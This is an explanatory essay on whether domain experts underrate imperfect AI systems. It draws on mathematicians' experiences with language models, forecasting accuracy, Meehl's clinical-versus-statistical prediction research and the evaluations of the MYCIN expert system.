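# Do domain experts underrate imperfect AI systems? The evidence and what it means for assessing AI capability

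## What it means to underrate a system that makes mistakes

To underrate an AI system is to believe that it does a task worse than it does. The people asked to judge a system are often experts in the task. For example, a hospital might ask its radiologists to evaluate software that reads scans, and a government might ask virologists to assess a chatbot's answers about viruses. Whether experts rate these systems too low is a new form of an old question, since psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas for seventy years. An imperfect system makes visible mistakes but may still match or beat the people who do the same work. Those mistakes are evidence of how well the system performs, but it is hard to know how much weight to give them.

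In *Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast that was online by the start of January 2026, the set theorist Joel David Hamkins said that the AI systems he had tried on mathematical questions, including paid ones, were "basically zero" help. They typically gave him "garbage answers". He was most frustrated when he pointed out exactly where an argument broke and the system replied that the argument was fine. He said he would refuse to talk again to a person who behaved like that. He expected such errors because, in his view, language models produce text that looks like a proof, and he thought the polish made the mistakes harder to catch. Polish had fooled him as an undergraduate too, when his typeset homework looked so much like a printed book that he stopped checking it and got terrible grades.

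Hamkins limited his verdict to current systems, conceded that he might be using them badly, and said that mathematicians he respects enormously find them helpful. He wondered, though, whether those mathematicians were supplying the ideas themselves.

Successes elsewhere at most suggest that Hamkins was mistaken. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from the same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every leading model had reached gold-medal standard at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad. But that is a contest for school pupils, and its problems are very different from research in set theory. Research results are more relevant. Haggstrom recounts in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the mathematician Terence Tao both announced new results in 2025 in which OpenAI's GPT-5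 had helped with key insights. Hamkins's suspicion about who supplied the ideas applies to those cases too. It is much harder to apply to what Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, described in May 2026 in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*. After 17 minutes the model returned a construction that improved a bound in number theory to the best possible one. Gowers said his own mathematical contribution was zero, according to The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*. By November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But those are later models, and Hamkins was talking about the ones he had at the time.

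A fair test would use questions of the kind Hamkins asks, chosen before anyone saw the answers. Hamkins would first write down the share of answers he expected to be correct. Researchers would then run the questions on the versions he used, and mathematicians would grade the answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. His verdict may have been accurate, but nobody can check it now because he named no versions and gave no number.

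The error that put him off is weaker evidence than the same error by a person would be. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5 and to a sample of people. The model got 82% right and the people averaged 67%, yet the model did worse than people on the problems that people find easy. How hard a problem was for people did not predict whether the model would solve it. When a person fails an easy problem, it is reasonable to infer that they will fail harder ones. Participants who had to predict the model's answers wrongly made the same inference about the model.

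### Domain experts, AI experts and superforecasters

A domain expert, such as Hamkins, is skilled in the field where people use the system but doesn't need to know how AI works. An AI expert builds or studies AI systems professionally. A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, most often about geopolitical events.

Set theorists, AI researchers and superforecasters know different things. A set theorist can identify the line where a proof fails but may not know which model came out last month. An AI researcher probably knows about the new model but cannot grade the proof. A superforecaster may be unable to do either, but is practised at turning scattered evidence into a probability. If set theorists guess low because they have seen only old models, that is not evidence that AI researchers, who have seen the new ones, also guess low. One person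 can also belong to two groups. Litt is a mathematics professor who has spent years evaluating AI models, so he poorly represents mathematicians without that experience.

In published surveys, "experts" often means people other than domain experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report on a monthly forecasting survey, counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts and treats superforecasters and the general public separately. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the survey, mentions AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers. Results depend on which group is asked. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated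 progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. His ranking is not evidence about how domain experts judge AI in their own fields, such as how radiologists judge radiology software.

One member of a group also doesn't necessarily represent the rest. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about how fast AI will advance. Hamkins and the colleagues who surprise him are a small example of this.

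### Level error, lag and forecast error

The claim that experts underrate AI can mean that they misjudge the system they tried, judge current AI by an older system, or expect too little of future systems. These mistakes have different causes, and an expert can make any one of them without the others.

A level error is the gap, in percentage points, between how well an expert thinks a system performs and how well that same version performs when measured. Lag is the age, in months, of the version the expert's impression is based on. A forecast error is the gap between the ability an expert predicts for a future date and the ability testers observe on that date.

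In January 2025, a hypothetical contract lawyer tries version A of a system that looks for risky clauses. She finds some silly mistakes and concludes that the system catches 45% of risky clauses. She does not try the system again. In January 2026, a colleague asks her how good it is now and how good it will be in a year. Testers measure each version on a fixed set of contracts.

| Date | Current version | Measured | The lawyer's figure |
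|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A | 60% | 45%, after trying A |
| January 2026 | B | 80% | 45%, still from her trial of A |
| January 2027 | C | 90% | 55%, predicted a year before |

Her level error is 15 points, the distance between her estimate of 45% and the 60% that version A scored. Her lag in January 2026 is twelve months. By then her estimate is 35 points below the current system's score, and 20 of those points come from improvement she did not see. Her forecast error is also 35 points. She correctly predicted a gain of 10 percentage points over the year, so the whole error comes from her starting estimate. Using version B for an afternoon might have helped her more than a lesson on AI trends, which would have made little difference.

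Real cases are less clear-cut. In April 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had a student ask ChatGPT twenty questions and posted the results online. Knuth (2023) found many of the answers impressive and some of them confidently wrong. One answer, about the number of chapters in a novel, seemed like the best so far but was almost entirely made up. The student told him that GPT-4 already did better than the version they were using, so his impression was already out of date. Nearly three years later, in *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI, because Claude Opus 4.6, a model then three weeks old, had solved part of a problem he had been working on for several weeks.

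The problem was to split the arrows of a certain network with m³ points into three closed routes, each visiting every point once. Claude found a construction for odd m in about an hour, on its thirty-first attempt, and Knuth proved that it always works. Knuth's friend Filip Stappers, who ran the session, had to restart it when Claude stopped on random errors. When he later asked for even m, Claude got stuck and eventually could no longer write working programs. A specialist who had asked only about even m would have formed a much lower opinion of the same model.

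### Poor performance and poor value

An expert can be right that a system is not good enough to use but not realise that it gets three proofs in ten right. This is mostly because whether a system is worth using also depends on how much work it takes to check its answers.

Suppose a mathematician needs w minutes to prove a lemma herself and c minutes to check a proof from a machine. The machine is right with probability p. If she always checks, and does the work herself when the check fails, she spends c + (1 − p)w minutes on average. That is less than w only if p is greater than c/w. With an hour to write and forty minutes to check, the machine has to be right more than two times in three before it saves her any time. Let her believe that it is right 30% of the time when the truth is 60%. She has underrated it by half, and she is still right not to use it. (The sum assumes that checking catches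 every error, which is exactly what Hamkins doubts. If some bad proofs slip past her, the machine has to be better still.)

Experts can also decide not to use a system for reasons that have little to do with its performance. In 2023, Knuth called some of ChatGPT's answers astonishingly impressive but left such research to others because he wanted to spend his time elsewhere. His refusal isn't evidence that he underrated the system. So we can't learn much about level error by counting the specialists who decline to use AI tools, unless someone also asked them how well they think the tools perform.

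### Calibration and log odds

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of fifty separate events, about ten of them should occur. If twenty-five occur, the forecaster's probabilities were too low. A single event is weak evidence of calibration either way. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt bet at 3 to 1 in March 2025 that AI tools would not, by 2030, autonomously produce papers on a level with the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Someone who offers those odds is acting as if the chance of such papers is no more than one in four. By February 2026 he expected to lose. That is a large change of mind, but a lost bet would not by itself show that his odds were bad, since events with a one-in-four chance do sometimes happen. Judging calibration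 requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of them among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

Log odds measure distances between probabilities, or between benchmark scores, in a way that takes account of the floor at 0% and the ceiling at 100%. The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. At 80% the odds are 4 and the log odds 1.39, and at 90% they are 9 and 2.20. The step from 80% to 90% is therefore 0.81, the same as the steps from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 60%. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about the same size as one from 10% to 20%. In log odds those steps are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. The choice of scale can change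 whether a forecast looks accurate. The contract lawyer predicted a rise from 45% to 55%, which is 0.40 in log odds, and the system went from 80% to 90%, which is 0.81. The rise she predicted was therefore the same as the actual one in percentage points, but only half as large in log odds.

### Evidence for a systematic bias

Showing that experts systematically underrate AI requires a record of what they believed, preferably a number each expert wrote down before seeing any results. It also requires measuring the same version of the system on the same task, under conditions like those the expert had in mind, because a paid model with tools can perform very differently from a free one without them. Finally, the experts' estimates must tend to be too low across many cases.

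Published accounts of people changing their minds about AI mostly fail this standard. *A skeptic's guide to generative AI coding* (COMBINE Lab, 2026) describes how a programming teacher gave the tools his or her own class projects, watched them fail or produce embarrassing work, and spoke out about their mistakes, then reconsidered after later successes. The low opinion may have been quite accurate for the versions that failed. There is a hint of bias in how the author set aside an early success with some difficult code and remained sceptical. But people who come round to a new technology are probably more likely to write about it than people who expected too much of it and gave up, so a collection of these accounts cannot show how common underrating is.

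Scored forecasts come closer to measuring underrating, at least in the sense of forecast error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median predictions with the scores that models reached. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the median was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 points too low. The apparent bias therefore depends on the benchmark, ranging from none on FrontierMath to serious on Cybench.

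The number of cases matters because an expert can guess low several times in a row by chance. If an expert is as likely to guess high as low, ten independent guesses will all be low about once in a thousand tries. But forecasts for different benchmarks may not be independent. If one unexpected advance raises scores on ten benchmarks together, ten low forecasts are closer to one mistake than to ten. Asking a thousand people about the same benchmark does not solve this problem.

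Researchers should look for overrating as seriously as they look for underrating, with the same tasks and the same scoring. One study from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tested predictions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus for both systematic optimism and systematic pessimism, and found that forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks. Another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux found overrating. The participants, who were not specialists, chose between a person and an AI system for two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the system solved 66% of each set. After sixty rounds in which participants saw whether each choice had succeeded, 34% of those who dealt with a human-like version of the system chose it for both sets, even though people did better on the easy one.

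## How statistical formulas compare with expert judgement

Researchers were comparing professionals with simple, imperfect formulas long before anyone built an AI system. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He recorded 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every one. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this study the earliest such comparison they know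 of.

In a 1954 book, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, generalized these contests by asking how best to combine a set of facts about a person into a prediction. Researchers call the prediction clinical when someone combines the facts in their head, whether that person is a psychiatrist or a member of an admissions committee, and mechanical when a fixed rule or formula combines them.

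Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, describe Meehl's distinction between gathering data and combining them as crucial. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impressions as its inputs. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a scale that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings, some as speculative as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The staff probably had an unfair advantage, since Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced the later ratings of how patients had done. The psychiatrists evidently made useful observations but lost accuracy when they combined them.

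### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, the expert and the formula predict the same cases from the same information, and researchers check both predictions against an outcome that becomes known later. If the cases differ, one side may have had easier ones. An expert who can decline to predict the hard cases also gets an easier set, so Grove and Meehl left out comparisons in which only the expert had that option.

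It is harder to give the expert and the formula equal information, because experts usually know things that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl accepted studies in which the expert had extra facts, but rejected any in which the formula used facts the expert lacked. If the expert does no better than the formula in these studies, having less information cannot be the reason, but if the expert does better, the extra facts might be.

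In a 1943 study by Sarbin, the experts had much more information than the formula. College counsellors predicted new students' grades from test scores, school records, a personality inventory, a measure of vocational interests, an eight-page form and an interview. The formula used only an aptitude score and high school grades. It was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men, explaining 8 percentage points more of the variation in men's grades.

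A comparison can unfairly favour a formula if it ignores shrinkage, the drop in a formula's accuracy when it is used on new people. This drop occurs because weights fitted to a sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

### What the meta-analyses found

In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 studies. He counted one as favouring the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 Grove, Zald and colleagues published *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis of many more studies, all on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

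An early summary of the same project, by Grove and Meehl, covered 136 studies. They counted a win for either side only when the gap in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the two were roughly level in 64. The tasks included diagnosing jaundice and predicting business failures and the winners of football games. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. They attributed these exceptions to chance and to the experts' extra information.

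The 64 ties matter as much as the formulas' 64 wins. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because a formula usually costs less, but that argument is about value for money. On accuracy alone, the evidence that formulas rarely lose is much stronger than the evidence that they usually win.

Statistical formulas were also more accurate than experts in narrower reviews, though the size of the gap varies. One review of predictions by mental health practitioners covered 67 studies from 56 years of research. In its most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. The advantage depended on the type of prediction, the type of formula and how much information the practitioners and the formulas each had.

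*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) is the main synthesis for hiring and university admissions. It pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The third column estimates what the formula could achieve with weights that suit the whole population. The last column gives a stricter estimate, using weights fitted to one sample and then applied to another.

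| Outcome | Experts | Formula, population estimate | Formula, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap is large for job performance, where the experts knew the jobs and organisations well and often had more information than the formula used. It disappears on the strict estimate for advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades. The training figures come from only two samples, totalling 188 people. In one small study of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings predicted later achievement better than the formula did, with a correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.54.

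### Why diagnostic rules looked weaker

The main contrary review comes from medicine. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies of 13 medical conditions, with 46 comparisons between doctors and diagnostic rules. They concluded that the rules were rarely superior. They included only studies in which the doctor and the rule judged the same patients, an objective test established who was ill, and the rule came from statistical analysis.

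Much of the disagreement comes from how they scored the comparisons. They recorded how many diagnoses the rule and the doctors each missed and how many patients each cleared, rather than a single accuracy figure. In 36 comparisons the two missed a similar share of diagnoses, and in 9 of those the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons, and raised fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. In the remaining 2 it missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms. The rule never did better on both measures in the same comparison. But the 9 in which it missed a similar share of diagnoses and raised fewer false alarms look like modest wins, and the 6 in which it missed more without raising fewer false alarms look like losses. That is closer to a draw than to a victory for the doctors, and nearly half of Grove and Meehl's results were draws too.

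Sanders and colleagues think the differences probably arise because doctors and rules use different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor misses 5 of them and sends 300 healthy people for tests. A more cautious rule misses 2 and sends 500 healthy people. The doctor makes fewer errors, 305 against 502. But the rule catches three more sick patients while ordering 200 more unnecessary tests, so it is the better choice if one missed diagnosis is worse than about 67 unnecessary tests. Someone who hears only that the rule "gets more cases wrong" could reject it for being cautious.

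These studies also tested rules in isolation. Doctors who use a rule alongside their own judgement may do better or worse than either.

### Why crude formulas do so well

Burgess's count succeeded even though it gave every fact equal weight. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg partly explained why. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted a formula that predicted the clinician's own ratings from the test scores, without using the true diagnoses. Every formula predicted the true diagnosis better than the clinician it copied. The margins were small, but according to Grove and Meehl the result has held up in 15 studies of various tasks.

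The copy wins because it is consistent. A clinician may give a test score great weight on Monday and little on Tuesday, while the formula always applies the clinician's average weights. A framework called the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s, makes this precise. The facts available to the expert are called cues. A researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the real outcomes and another to the expert's judgements. The expert's accuracy is then

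r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgements and the formula fitted to those judgements. It measures how consistently the expert weighs the cues.
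- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the expert's average weights are close to the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert's departures from his or her usual weights track something real that the best formula misses.

The equation comes from splitting each outcome and each judgement into the part its formula reproduces and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues, so only two terms remain, one for the formulas and one for the remainders.

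In a field where the best formula correlates 0.70 with outcomes (Re = 0.7), an expert with good but imperfect weights (G = 0.9), fair consistency (Rs = 0.7) and no extra insight (C = 0) would correlate 0.44 with outcomes (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). A formula that copies the expert's average weights would correlate 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7), because it applies them with perfect consistency. Inconsistency therefore accounts for 0.19 of the expert's 0.26 shortfall from the best formula, and imperfect weights account for the other 0.07.

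With enough insight, the expert could match the copy. With these numbers the second term of the equation is 0.51 × C, so the two are equal when 0.44 + 0.51 × C = 0.63, which gives a C of about 0.37. Matching the best formula would take a C of about 0.51. Real experts seldom seem to come close, since Kuncel and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of lens model studies in which C was typically zero or very small. When Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann corrected such studies for statistical artefacts, replacing judges with models of them looked even more successful.

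Small amounts of private knowledge count for more, however, in fields where the best formula is poor. If it reached only 0.4 instead of 0.7, a C of about 0.17 would be enough for the expert to match the copy.

Weights also matter less than one might expect. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes wrote about "improper" linear models, meaning weighted sums with unoptimised weights. Suppose three uncorrelated cues, measured on the same scale, have optimal weights of 3, 2 and 1. An equally weighted sum still correlates (3 + 2 + 1)/(√3 × √14), or 0.93, with the optimally weighted sum. If the optimal sum correlates 0.60 with the outcome, the equally weighted sum correlates 0.56. If the cues correlate 0.3 with one another, the correlation between the two sums rises from 0.93 to 0.97. Getting a cue's direction wrong matters much more. With uncorrelated cues, subtracting the third cue instead of adding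 it lowers the correlation between the sums from 0.93 to 0.62.

A crude formula therefore needs someone, often an expert, who knows which facts matter and in which direction. Burgess relied on expert opinion for this, and a panel could combine its members' ratings in a similar way. Fitted weights did better than unweighted sums in Grove and Meehl's data, so crude formulas are not the best available. But random weights have done as well as weights copied from judges, so Goldberg's result is better evidence for the value of consistency than for clinicians' skill at choosing weights.

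### Broken legs

Meehl himself described the most convincing case for overruling a formula. In his example, a sociologist's formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, so nobody should trust the 84% estimate. Each such fact is too rare for the formula to include, but there are many kinds, and together they may affect a fair number of people.

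Experts who overrule a formula often believe they have seen a "broken leg", a special fact that the formula misses. Grove and Meehl reply that if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate than it overall, because the two are right equally often when they agree. Studies show that experts are not more accurate. The argument is sound for yes-or-no predictions, but it covers all disagreements, and many of those probably come from the inconsistency that Goldberg found rather than from special facts.

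Useful exceptions to a formula could therefore exist without being noticed. In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, an expert and a formula agree on 80, and both are right in 56 of those. They disagree on the other 20. In 5 of these, the expert has noticed something like a broken leg and is right 4 times. In the other 15, the expert has just been inconsistent and is also right 4 times. The expert's total is 64 and the formula's is 68. Someone who followed the formula except in the 5 special cases would get 71, three more than by never overruling it.

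Only data can therefore show how often experts use such exceptions well, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had examined this. The low values of C suggest that real broken legs are rare, or that experts also act on so many false ones that the benefit disappears. Grove and Meehl provisionally advised overruling a formula only occasionally, with a high threshold. The professor's cast meets that threshold because anyone can see it and everyone agrees on what it prevents, but neither is true of a parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed.

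### The objections to formulas

Grove and Meehl collected 17 objections from practitioners, most of which they thought were confused. One was that professionals use both formulas and judgement, so there is nothing to argue about. They replied that the two methods often disagree about the same person, and a dental school cannot both admit and reject an applicant. Another objection was that the studies describe other clinicians, not the one objecting. But if one or two clinicians in a hundred beat the formula, a clinician needs a record of past predictions before claiming to be one of them.

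Many practitioners objected that statistics describe groups, while they deal with a unique person. Grove and Meehl reply with a forced game of Russian roulette, in which the player must choose between a six-chamber revolver with one live round and one with five live rounds. The odds matter even though the player will pull the trigger only once. Grove and Meehl concede that the objection reflects a real difficulty. One person belongs to many groups with different odds, and no rule settles which group is the right one. Meehl's own chance of dying within a year, for example, rose when they took account of his damaged heart valve and fell again when they added his five-mile daily walks.

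Practitioners also doubted that a formula from another clinic or another decade would suit their own patients. This objection is serious because the formula's weights could be wrong for a new population. But a clinician's experience also comes from particular places and years, and formulas still predict well with wrong weights unless the direction of a predictor's effect changes. A clinic can check by counting the formula's correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. Kuncel and colleagues add that the dimensions of job performance have stayed stable for decades, which helps formulas in hiring, an advantage they would not have in a field that changes quickly.

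In a study by Goldberg, judges who got immediate feedback on 861 trials were still much less accurate than a simple sum of four variables. Some hoped that clinicians would outperform formulas if they learned from their mistakes, but Grove and Meehl point out that feedback can improve the formula too.

The objection about cost is stronger than Grove and Meehl allow. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl also report that a commercial computer interpretation of a personality test cost about $30, when a clinician earning $30 an hour could do the job in 10 to 40 minutes. If the two were equally accurate, the clinician would be the better choice in that case because they would cost less.

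### What clinicians believed

Grove and Meehl were sure that most practitioners were wrong about formulas. They mainly blamed poor scientific education, but also fear of losing work, professional pride and a general dislike of machines that compete with human minds. They wrote that many psychologists did not know anyone had compared formulas with expert judgement. These are the impressions of two participants in a long dispute, who did not quantify them.

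The available surveys mostly measure how often people use formulas rather than what they think of them. A 1987 survey cited by Kuncel and colleagues found that 2% of people who assessed individuals for employers used purely mechanical methods, while close to half combined statistics with judgement. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) say that practitioners and policy makers seldom combine information mechanically. As with AI tools, low use is weak evidence of a low opinion, since there may be no formula for the task or an employer may expect a personal judgement.

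The evidence about how clinicians see themselves is better. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* pooled 75 studies with 4,607 clinicians and found that experience improved accuracy by about an eighth of a standard deviation, a small effect that fits poorly with clinicians' faith in experience. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* covered 36 studies and found a correlation of only 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy.

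An expert who overrates his own judgement can appear to underrate a formula. Suppose a psychiatrist knows that a formula is right 70% of the time and believes that he is right 80% of the time, but he is actually right 65% of the time. He will reject the formula and make worse predictions as a result, even though he is correct about the formula's accuracy. A record of his own results might help him, but more information about the formula would not.

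The meta-analyses measured accuracy, not what experts expected of the formula, so they cannot distinguish this psychiatrist from one who thinks the formula is right only half the time. Experiments on algorithm aversion, the tendency to choose a human over an algorithm that performs better, come closer to measuring expectations because they record people's choices. The Illinois parole study could have measured expectations by asking the three psychiatrists, before the outcomes were known, what share of Burgess's predictions they expected to be right.

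## Why accurate expert systems went unused

In the 1960s, researchers began writing programs that drew conclusions from specialists' knowledge instead of from a formula fitted to past cases. These programs, called expert systems, combined rules with a general procedure for chaining them together. Each rule had the form "if these things are true, this conclusion is likely", and programmers got the rules by interviewing specialists repeatedly.

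A team at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on treating serious infections. It had about 450 rules and 1,000 further facts. It worked backwards from a possible conclusion, such as that a certain bacterium was a likely cause, by looking for rules that supported the conclusion and then for rules that could establish the conditions of those rules. When it ran out of rules, it prompted the doctor for a fact, such as the patient's age. The doctor could ask why the fact was needed, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply. In a blinded test it did about as well as infectious disease specialists, but it was never used on a hospital ward.

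### MYCIN's three evaluations

The team first tested MYCIN on bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood). *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1984 book on the project, reports that five infectious disease doctors at Stanford reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients and approved of just under 75% of it. The team thought this was too low for a truly expert program, so they refined the rules and recruited ten evaluators, five of them from other centres. Approval was again about 75%.

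The evaluators in both studies knew they were judging a program. In the first study, the team saw signs that the evaluators were using different, and perhaps stricter, criteria than they would for a human consultant. In the second, one evaluator doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is" and thought a doctor would have to see the patient to judge. That may be true, but a specialist advising by telephone has not seen the patient either.

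The MYCIN team wanted 90% approval from its evaluators before the system went into clinical use. Nobody had measured how often these evaluators would approve of a specialist's advice, so the team didn't know whether any doctor could reach 90%.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by hiding the source of each prescription and comparing MYCIN with people. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed drugs for every patient, using the same written summary of each case. The treatment the patients had actually received was the tenth set of prescriptions.

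Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. They read the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. Each specialist first wrote down their own treatment, then rated each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

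| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of acceptable | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the prescription | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five specialists, on average | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

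MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best of the five specialists by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, this suggests that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but doesn't show that it was better. The patients' own doctors also never missed a treatable cause, partly because they prescribed several broad drugs at once. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

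Two evaluators chosen at random would agree on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. In one case, four evaluators chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rejected MYCIN's choice. A later analysis scored the evaluators' own prescriptions in roughly the same way as MYCIN's. The evaluators averaged 70%, and half of them scored higher than MYCIN. The evaluators, who were national authorities, may therefore have been slightly better than MYCIN, even though the Stanford specialists were not.

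MYCIN's approval rate was no higher when the source was hidden. Most evaluators accepted its advice in 70% of the meningitis cases, compared with about 75% of the earlier cases. But the meningitis study covered a different disease and used deliberately hard cases, so the three studies cannot show how much knowing the source affected the evaluators. Later experiments that change only the label on a piece of work can measure this effect. The third study did show that 75% was a good score. MYCIN's team had underrated the system by comparing it with a standard that the Stanford specialists did not meet.

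### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team planned to try MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped work on the medical rules in 1978, a year before the favourable results were published. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, gives several reasons. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer science side of the project could get funding, and the medical collaborators were moving on. MYCIN also needed computers that hospitals and doctors' offices did not have, and it covered too few infections to justify buying them.

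MYCIN was also tedious to use. A consultation usually meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, even though some of the answers were available from other computers in the building. Doctors could not start with the facts they thought most important, but had to wait for MYCIN to ask about them. Most would rather have telephoned a specialist. The team also suspected that doctors at a teaching hospital needed less help with prescribing than other doctors did, or did not want it.

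Doctors on the wards never had a chance to reject MYCIN, so its absence from hospitals is not evidence that they thought its advice was poor.

### A program for abdominal pain

Doctors in several British hospitals did use a program that F. T. de Dombal and colleagues had developed in Leeds. It estimated the probabilities of seven causes of sudden abdominal pain, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain that needed no surgery. It was not strictly an expert system, because its probabilities came from records of past patients. The program used Bayes' rule, which starts with how common each disease is and adjusts for how often people with that disease have the patient's symptoms. Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* reports that accuracy fell significantly when the developers replaced the recorded frequencies with clinicians' own estimates. That fits the earlier evidence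 that experts are better at choosing the relevant facts than at combining them.

In a 1971 trial with 304 patients, the program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%. The doctors did not see the program's answers. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the program, because it used findings from the patient's first examination by a registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, while senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program also could not recognise the rarer conditions that eight patients had, and the researchers counted all eight cases as errors.

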